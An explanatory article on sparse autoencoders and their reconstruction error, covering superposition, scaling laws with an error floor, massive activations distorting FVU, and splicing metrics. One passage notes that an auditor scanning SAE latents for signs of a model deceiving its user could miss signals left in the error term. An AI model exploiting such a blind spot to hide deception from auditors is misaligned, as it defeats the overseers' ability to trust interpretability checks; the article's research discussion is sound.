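# The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders: anomaly or refutation?

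## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what does it leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a long list. Researchers train SAEs because the raw numbers mean little to people, while many of the patterns match something a person can name, such as brain science or the Golden Gate Bridge. In practice the sum never exactly matches the original numbers, and researchers call the difference the reconstruction error.

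SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. For several years SAEs have been one of the main tools for narrowing that gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) ranks SAEs and their relatives as the most popular methods of their kind, but lists reconstruction errors that are "too high" first among their limitations. These errors may mean that the tool needs more work, or they may be evidence that it rests on a false picture of how networks store information. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists face this sort of choice all the time, and that they often do well to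 keep a theory despite results that seem to contradict it.

### From neurons to directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, every token has a vector, or list of numbers, called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that whatever a layer adds stays in the running sum until a later layer cancels it.

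Each number in a layer's activation is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to only one kind of input, as a neuron for French or for dates would, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds. This makes an activation hard to interpret one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the study's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

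Reading the residual stream number by number is even less promising, because its individual slots have no special status, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. One could rotate the whole vector, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read it, and have a model that behaves identically with different numbers in each slot.

Elhage and her co-authors therefore think in terms of directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of the vector, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known illustration comes from older word-embedding models, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If two features (the field's loose word for the properties that a model represents) are active with strengths *a*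 and *b*, the activation is *a* times the direction of one plus *b* times the direction of the other. One practical argument for the hypothesis is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in a single step by weighting its inputs.

The linear representation hypothesis has shifted a little since 2022. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-models study, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original wording combined two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He now thinks the second claim is the deeper one. SAEs, as researchers usually build them, assume both, since each dictionary entry is a single direction with a single strength. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that *some* concepts are directions,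 from a strong version, that all of them are. SAEs' success at finding nameable patterns supports the weak version, but a perfect reconstruction from a short sum of directions would require something much closer to the strong one.

### Superposition

If features are directions, superposition is the proposal that a model with *n* numbers per activation can represent more than *n* features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. An *n*-dimensional space holds at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature adds a faint false signal to readouts along the directions it overlaps. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active, since two overlapping features seldom occur together.

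In the smallest case, two features that are never negative share one line, with one stored as movement to the right of zero and the other as movement to the left. When only one is active, a readout that ignores negative values recovers its strength exactly and gives zero for the other. When both are active, they partly cancel and the readout fails, but this almost never happens if each feature is rare. Shi and colleagues state the general result that, as the two features become sparser, the unexplained share of their variance approaches zero with such a readout, whereas every purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

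Elhage and colleagues observed this in training. They gave a tiny network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition has been shown in toy networks, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't settle the question, because they can arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if the feature directions are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, every neuron will respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different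 next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

Still, if the hypothesis holds, it suggests a way to find the features. Principal component analysis and similar techniques return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they can't list all the features of a layer that has more features than dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues argued that, since superposition is useful only when features are sparse, one might recover the features by looking for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. Mathematicians and neuroscientists already called this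 problem sparse dictionary learning.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a cheap way to do sparse dictionary learning. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes how strongly each entry of the dictionary is present; the decoder adds the entries back up. The entries themselves go by the name of latents, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. ("Latent" is the safer word because "feature" suggests that the entry corresponds to something the model itself uses, which is what researchers are trying to find out.) In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the equations are:

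$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The encoder first subtracts a fixed offset, *b*<sub>pre</sub>, from the activation. For each latent, it then takes a weighted sum of the result, using that latent's row of the matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> as the weights, and adds the latent's bias from *b*<sub>enc</sub>. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so a latent with a negative bias stays off until its weighted sum exceeds the size of that bias. The output, *z*, is a long list of latent strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, by the latent's strength, sums the results, and adds *b*<sub>pre</sub> back to produce the reconstruction, *x̂*.

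Training adjusts all these weights to make the loss, ℒ, small. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction, so it falls as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. The second term is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a number that the researchers choose, so it rises with the SAE's total activity. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. The loss does not depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it let them use the latents' effects on the model's output as an independent check.

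The penalty adds to the error by making the SAE underestimate the strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for a feature whose true strength is *a*. If the latent's strength is *z*, its loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. A feature with a true strength below λ/2 disappears altogether. To avoid shrinkage, Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps any strength above a learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their strength.

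Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE could copy every activation perfectly by using two latents for each number in the activation, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Its latents would then only restate the neurons. Allowing only a few latents to be active on each token forces the SAE to find patterns that recur. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover a long list of strengths from a much shorter vector, a problem that has no unique answer unless most of the strengths are zero.

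But with fewer active latents, an SAE has fewer pieces with which to rebuild the activation, so at a given width, a tighter limit on active latents generally means a larger error. Researchers have to pick a point on that trade-off, and making the dictionary enormous doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token would rebuild everything perfectly by devoting a latent to every possible activation, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Low error therefore matters only at a modest width and with few latents active. The right number of active latents isn't obvious. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active latents led to latents that mix correlated features, while too many led to degenerate solutions.

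The encoder is a further compromise. Finding the best sparse combination for an activation is a hard search problem, and specialised algorithms do it better than one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so an SAE may fall short of the best reconstruction that its own dictionary allows. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method because it could handle their 8 billion training activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. Shi and colleagues note that this concern has not been tested empirically.

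### Measuring the remainder

The reconstruction error on a token is the vector *e* = *x* − *x̂*, the original activation minus the reconstruction. An SAE is described by its width and its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Gao and colleagues used a width of 131,072 and an L0 of 128 in comparisons. With those settings, about one latent in a thousand is active at a time.

To compare errors across layers and models, researchers use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation.

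A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be *x* = (3, 4, 0.5), and take the mean activation as zero, so that the squared length of *x* stands in for the variance. Suppose two latents are active, one pointing along the first axis with strength 3 and the other along the second axis with strength 3.6. The reconstruction is (3, 3.6, 0), and the error is what remains:

$$e = (3, 4, 0.5) - (3, 3.6, 0) = (0, 0.4, 0.5)$$

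The squared length of the error is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 0.25 = 25.25. Dividing gives 0.016, so 1.6% of the variance is unexplained. (A real FVU averages over many thousands of tokens.)

This FVU of 1.6% is much lower than that of real SAEs. For Anthropic's SAEs on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, Shi and colleagues list at least 65% of variance explained, which leaves an FVU of up to 35%. But because the FVU compares squared lengths, even 1.6% means that the error is about 13% as long as the activation. The 0.4 in the error is a shortfall in something the SAE did find, of the kind that shrinkage produces. The 0.5 is the entire third component, for which no latent was active. If a later layer of the model reads only that third component, it loses all of its input even though the FVU is low.

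Researchers check for this by splicing, which means running the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. They then measure how much the model's prediction loss rises.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

The error is nicknamed "dark matter," which has caused some confusion because two groups used the term for different things within a few months of each other.

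Olah introduced his version of dark matter in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. His team had trained an SAE on Claude that resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. The dark matter would be the features too rare for any practical dictionary to pick up. He thought they might be the vast majority of all features, though individually less important because they come up so rarely.

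Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" to mean the variance that an SAE fails to explain. They study the SAE's error vector on each token, which we can compute for any SAE without knowing what features the model has.

The two notions overlap only partly. If the dictionary lacks a feature for a particular coffee shop, that feature contributes to the error vector only on the rare tokens where the shop comes up. Any one such feature is therefore invisible in an average like the FVU, although a hundred million of them together might not be. Much of an error vector may also have nothing to do with undiscovered features. In the small example, the missing 0.4 belongs to a latent that was present and active. Only the missing 0.5 could be a feature that the dictionary lacks, and it could equally be a latent that failed to switch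 on, or a kind of structure that no single direction captures. Shi and colleagues found the label applied to other quantities as well, including a share of prompts that researchers couldn't explain to their own satisfaction.

From here on, "dark matter" means the error vector, as it does for Engels and colleagues. One hypothesis is that this vector contains the missing features Olah describes.

### What an explanation of the latents misses

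By the definitions above, every activation exactly equals the offset, plus the active latents times their directions, plus the error. An SAE names only the latents, but the model's later layers take the whole activation as input, including the error. An explanation of a model's answer that lists the active latents therefore covers only the reconstruction and omits whatever the error contributed.

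Bricken and colleagues include this concern in their standard for a good decomposition. People should be able to say when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss. Without that last requirement, a dictionary of perfectly clear latents could meet the standard while describing only a minor part of the computation. Some researchers add the error to their diagrams of a model's computation as an error node, so that the totals are correct. Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate, because the error node holds "everything else".

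How much the reconstruction error matters depends on how the SAE is used. A large error is tolerable if the SAE only suggests hypotheses for other experiments to test, but not if it is meant to provide assurance, unless we know what the error contains. Suppose an auditor checks the active latents for signs that a model is deceiving its user and finds none. That result applies only to the reconstruction, *x̂*. If such a sign was in the error, *e*, the model's later layers still received it, but the auditor could not have found it by checking the latents.

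## Does a larger dictionary remove the error?

Training a wider SAE is the obvious way to reduce the part of the activations that an auditor cannot see. With more latents, an SAE can reconstruct each activation more closely, and a feature that a smaller dictionary lacked may get its own latent. Widening lowers the error in every series of SAEs described below. But each doubling usually reduces the error by less than the one before, and when researchers at OpenAI fitted a formula to the trend in 2024, they got a better fit by assuming that some error would remain at any width.

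### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a loss falls as something else grows. Most are power laws, in which each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths on the residual stream of GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, until the error stopped improving. They rescaled every activation to length one beforehand. They also divided the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, which makes their figure an FVU of the rescaled activations. With *n* for the width and *k* for the number of active latents (in a TopK SAE, *k* is the L0), their law is

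$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and the fitted constants are α = −0.50, β<sub>k</sub> = 0.26, β<sub>n</sub> = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The left-hand exponential is the reducible part, the error that more latents can remove. At fixed *k*, it is a power law in the width with exponent β<sub>n</sub> + γ ln *k*. At *k* = 128, ln *k* is 4.852, so the exponent is −0.017 − 0.042 × 4.852 = −0.221, and each doubling of the width multiplies the reducible part by about 0.86. Because γ is negative, the power law is steeper at larger *k* (the exponent is only −0.163 at *k* = 32), so widening the dictionary helps more when more latents can be active at once. Activating more latents also lowers the reducible part in any dictionary of more than about 500 latents, because γ then outweighs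 the positive β<sub>k</sub>.

The right-hand exponential is the error floor. It depends on *k* but not on *n*, so widening the dictionary leaves it unchanged, and quadrupling *k* lowers it by only 11%.

For *k* = 128, the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 4.852) = exp(−1.732) = 0.177. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, ln *n* is 11.784 and the four terms in the left-hand exponent add up to −1.840, so the reducible part is exp(−1.840) = 0.159. With 16.8 million latents, ln *n* is 16.636, the terms add up to −2.911, and the reducible part is 0.054. The table also includes the same calculations for *k* = 32.

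| Active latents (*k*) | Width (*n*) | Reducible part | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At *k* = 128, using 128 times as many latents removes two-thirds of the reducible error but less than a third of the total error, which falls from about 0.34 to 0.23. Three-quarters of the remaining error is the irreducible floor. By the same formula, reducing the total to 0.20 would take roughly 800 million latents. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for an SAE's error to settle grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.65</sup> on GPT-4, so the 128-fold widening also needs about 23 times as much training data.

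They also warn against reading too much into the part of the error that does fall. A wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck, because the choice of which *k* latents to activate carries more information when there are more to choose from. Widening the dictionary would therefore reduce the error somewhat even if the extra latents were meaningless.

### Why a floor?

Gao and colleagues had not expected the power law for reconstruction error to need a constant term, since a dictionary of unlimited width can rebuild every activation perfectly. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a constant term makes it bend. Adding the constant substantially improved the fit, both for SAEs trained to convergence and for a series that measured the lowest error reachable with a given amount of computing.

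They say they don't fully understand why. They guess that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with width for the less structured ones. To test the extreme case of pure noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers, with *k* = 32, and got an exponent of −0.04. The exponent was about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose activations also have 768 numbers. Making the dictionary 128 times wider removes 72% of the error if the exponent is −0.26, but only 18% if it is −0.04. Error that shrinks this slowly would be hard to tell from a constant across the widths that anyone has trained.

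So the error may still be falling as the dictionary grows, but too slowly to see. The difference between a floor and a very slow decline hardly matters for training SAEs, but it does matter for interpreting the error, and the experiment can't settle it. The experiment shows that noise *would* produce this pattern, not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Any structure that a short sum of directions fits badly, such as a concept that the model represents along a curve, could leave a similar error, and Gao and colleagues mention other kinds of structure as a possibility. Engels and colleagues, using a different method, also found a part of the error that stays about constant as the SAE widens.

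The evidence for the law is narrow. It comes from one layer of one model family, and the error depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, the FVU rose from layer to layer until near the end of the network. The training texts were only 64 tokens long. Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are active on them, so longer texts would probably raise the error. The formula applies only when *k* is small compared with the size of the activation. In GPT-2 small, the trends broke down around *k* = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens and became harder to interpret.

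The figure for 16.8 million latents, in the bottom row of the table, is also extrapolated from the trend. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of computing budget before it converged and left it out of the series.

A separate set of eight SAEs, from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), gives some support for the flattening. They were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. From 3,072 latents upwards, their L0 stayed between 42 and 44, so their errors are comparable. Over that range, mean squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.63, 1.46, 1.33, 1.21 and 1.14 with successive doublings of width, or by 14%, 10%, 9%, 9% and 6%. Under a pure power law the percentage would stay the same, while a floor would make it shrink. However, all these SAEs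 were trained on the same 300 million tokens, and wider ones need more, so undertraining may account for some of the slowdown.

The error is also harder to reduce in larger language models. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture but differ in size, with *k* fixed at 32. The larger the model, the wider the SAE had to be to reach a given error, and the less each doubling of the width reduced the error. A width that seems ample for a small research model may therefore be too small for a large commercial one.

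### What do the extra latents represent?

Some of the latents a larger dictionary adds represent rarer concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary generally has to be to contain a latent for it. Their larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

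The training loss gives a reason to expect this. A latent lowers the average error only on the tokens where it is active, so training favours patterns that are common or strong. Suppose a concept comes up once in a million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance when it does. A perfect latent for it would lower the FVU by 0.0000001. Perfect latents for a million such concepts would together lower it by 0.1. A dictionary can therefore gain many nameable latents, such as ones for Olah's coffee shops, while its FVU barely falls.

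An SAE's nominal width can also overstate the number of latents in use, because many latents in a wide SAE go "dead", meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in the largest SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues. In their own tests without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, partly by adding a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

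Leask and colleagues tested more directly what a wider dictionary adds. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a single latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On GPT-2 small, latents below that threshold did tend to improve the reconstruction, and latents above it tended to harm it.

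By that test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, or 43%, had no close match in the SAE half its width. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's error was also higher on those tokens, but the increase was only half as large. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 latents. This is good evidence that part of a small SAE's error comes from features it lacks, and that a wider SAE can recover them.

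The other 879 latents are less encouraging. Some are more specific versions of a latent in the smaller SAE, an effect called feature splitting, and others combine several of its latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity constraint favours the larger dictionary's solution, although it contains no colour or shape that the smaller one lacked.

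They tested for such merging by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions using about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, German, and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something these entries don't capture.

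Merging reduces the error at a given L0 because when one latent replaces two, another latent can be active in the freed slot. This probably accounts for some of the decrease in error described by the scaling law. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no SAE anywhere near the size of Anthropic's largest, but they conclude that no single width yields a complete list of basic features. They recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task.

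The range of text an SAE has to cover also affects its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained for a single domain with Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every L0. A single domain has fewer features to cover, so this fits the idea that a good share of the error in general dictionaries comes from content they have no room for. However, the specialised SAEs reduce the error by covering less content.

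### Can the FVU be trusted?

These comparisons rely heavily on one score, the FVU. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), for instance, uses it as the main metric to rank a new SAE design against older ones on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Delisle and Tan (2026) argue in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in many models the FVU is nearly meaningless as a measure of how much an SAE has captured.

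The problem starts with massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few slots of the activation on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Attention moves information between tokens, and models appear to use these outliers to mark tokens that attention can be directed to when there is no useful information to move. Because variance is an average of squares, a few very large values can dominate it. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

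An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, since the loss punishes large misses severely. This flatters its FVU. Write *w*<sub>1</sub> for PC1's share of the variance, and call everything outside PC1 the content. The total FVU is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

If the error along PC1 is close to zero, the first product drops out, and

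$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{content}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and an SAE fails to explain 30% of the rest, its FVU will be 0.3%. The formula requires information only about the activations, not the SAE. Delisle and Tan checked it against SAEs for nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

The extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. PC1 holds 99.89% of its variance at the middle layer. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content unexplained, so the total-variance score understated the error by a factor of about 890. The table shows six of their nine models. All the SAEs have 64 active latents per token, and the final column shows the result of a repair explained below.

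| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest total FVU, but their content FVU is lower than that of the Llama and Pythia SAEs. Differences in total FVU between models therefore mostly reflect how lopsided the models are.

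An SAE seems to deserve credit for reconstructing PC1 accurately if the question is whether the reconstruction can replace the original activation, since PC1 is part of that activation and the model uses it. But researchers train SAEs to find out what a model represents, and they learn little about that from a signal that mainly serves as a default target for attention.

Comparisons between widths are more reliable. For a single layer of a single model, *w*<sub>1</sub> is fixed, so the total and the content FVU rise and fall together. When Delisle and Tan doubled the width of SAEs on GPT-2 from 3,072 to 6,144, both fell by 12%, with the content FVU going from 14.9% to 13.1%. Doubling the active latents from 64 to 128 instead lowered the content FVU to 11.3%, twice the reduction. Their result calls into question the height of a curve like Gao and colleagues', but not its shape.

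### Removing the dominant direction

In a repair they call a bypass, Delisle and Tan find PC1 from a sample of activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. When they need a full reconstruction, they add the exact PC1 component back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the signal it needs for attention, but the SAE's latents no longer have to produce it.

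This helps because a standard SAE wastes latents on PC1. Two latents that each point partly along PC1 can reconstruct it exactly if their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel, and there are infinitely many such pairs. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strengths, so nothing in the loss favours a single latent pointing straight along PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to represent the content.

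The clearest sign of the waste is that it differs from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they deleted each one. In the five worst-affected models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 for a random 50. Deleting one of these top latents raises the loss so much because it breaks the cancellation, which makes an arbitrary latent look like an important concept. To test this explanation on GPT-2, they added a penalty on the latents' strengths, which discourages roundabout combinations. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while the number of active latents and the error barely changed.

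With the bypass, the share recurring rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Content FVU fell in all nine models for which Delisle and Tan report it, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the others. The splice cost fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6–11% elsewhere. Part of this improvement comes from the bypass carrying one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, 68–80% of the improvement in content FVU remained in three models, and 99.4% remained in Qwen.

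The bypass is useful against the reconstruction error in one model and marginal in the rest. Even with it, the SAEs left between 11% and 28% of the content unexplained. These SAEs were small, with four latents per activation dimension and 5 million training activations from Wikipedia text, so a wider one would leave less. The bypass also does nothing where the problem is absent. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93–94% of the variance in the tested early and middle layers but only 11% in the last, where the top latents already recurred without the bypass.

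How much this affects published dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, Google's most recent release, as covering the whole Gemma 3 family. Delisle and Tan found that its content FVU is typically 2.1 times its total FVU, so a dictionary with a reported FVU of 10% would leave about 21% of the content unexplained. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 release for Alibaba's models, the typical ratio was 98.8. But its makers had excluded extremely large activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan dropped the largest 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which covers one of Meta's Llama models, were hardly affected, with ratios of 1.02 to 1.05.

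OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 are also unaffected, but only because Gao and colleagues rescaled the activations before training. For one of these SAEs, the content FVU is 1.03 times the total FVU on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total on the original ones. Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way before fitting their scaling law, so a dominant direction probably doesn't distort the law's floor of 0.177 by much. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because GPT-4's activations are not public.

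## What happens to a model when the reconstruction replaces the activation?

Splicing measures how much the language model depends on what the reconstruction leaves out, whereas the FVU measures only the size of the error. Using one good SAE in one layer seems to do little damage by the score that most papers report, but OpenAI's researchers found the damage considerable when they expressed it as lost training compute. Using SAEs in several layers at once can make the model useless.

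### How splicing works

In a splicing experiment, researchers run the model twice on the same text. They first run it normally and record its predictions. In the second run, they replace each token's activation *x* at the chosen layer with the reconstruction *x̂*, and the later layers compute from *x̂*. Because *x̂* = *x* − *e*, splicing removes the error vector *e* from each activation.

Replacing the activation with its reconstruction is a demanding test in the residual stream, because later layers have no other source for whatever the reconstruction omits. An SAE trained on the output of a single attention layer replaces only what that layer adds to the stream, so its errors usually do less harm.

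The model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5%, and a loss of 3 nats to 5%. The splice cost is the average loss in the second run minus the average loss in the first.

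### The "loss recovered" score

A splice cost of 0.2 nats is hard to judge on its own. Papers therefore often report the loss recovered, which compares the splice with what happens when researchers set the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{splice}}{L_{zero} - L_{intact}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, the spliced model a loss of 3, and the model with a zeroed activation a loss of 13. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. This overstates how much of the model's ability the SAE preserved, because the baseline is so poor. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the earlier layers computed about the text. A loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 that comes from giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Almost any reconstruction that leaves the model working therefore gets a high score.

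The table extends the example to other increases in loss from splicing. Its last column gives a stricter score from a blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026). This score is 100% for a perfect splice and 0% when the loss doubles.

| Loss when spliced | Splice cost | Loss recovered | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95% |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 98.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 90.9% | 50% |
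| 4 | 2 | 81.8% | 0% |

An SAE that doubles the model's loss still scores 82% on the usual measure, the share of loss recovered. Anders and Bloom (2024) report in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally considered good score 80–99%, and they warn that an SAE at 80% can reduce a model to the level of a much smaller one. Dividing the increase in loss by the intact model's own loss gives a stricter score, but it isn't directly comparable between models with different starting losses.

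Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural scale, the amount of pretraining compute needed to produce a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. Their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on the zeroing baseline, but splicing it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures for this splice differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so most of the compute goes to reducing the loss by the last few tenths of a nat.

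The 10% figure is the better guide to how much the error matters, but it isn't exact. The SAE had not finished training, and a converged one would presumably do better. The conversion also requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family, which outsiders rarely know. And even at equal loss, the spliced GPT-4 could be worse than the smaller model at some things and better at others.

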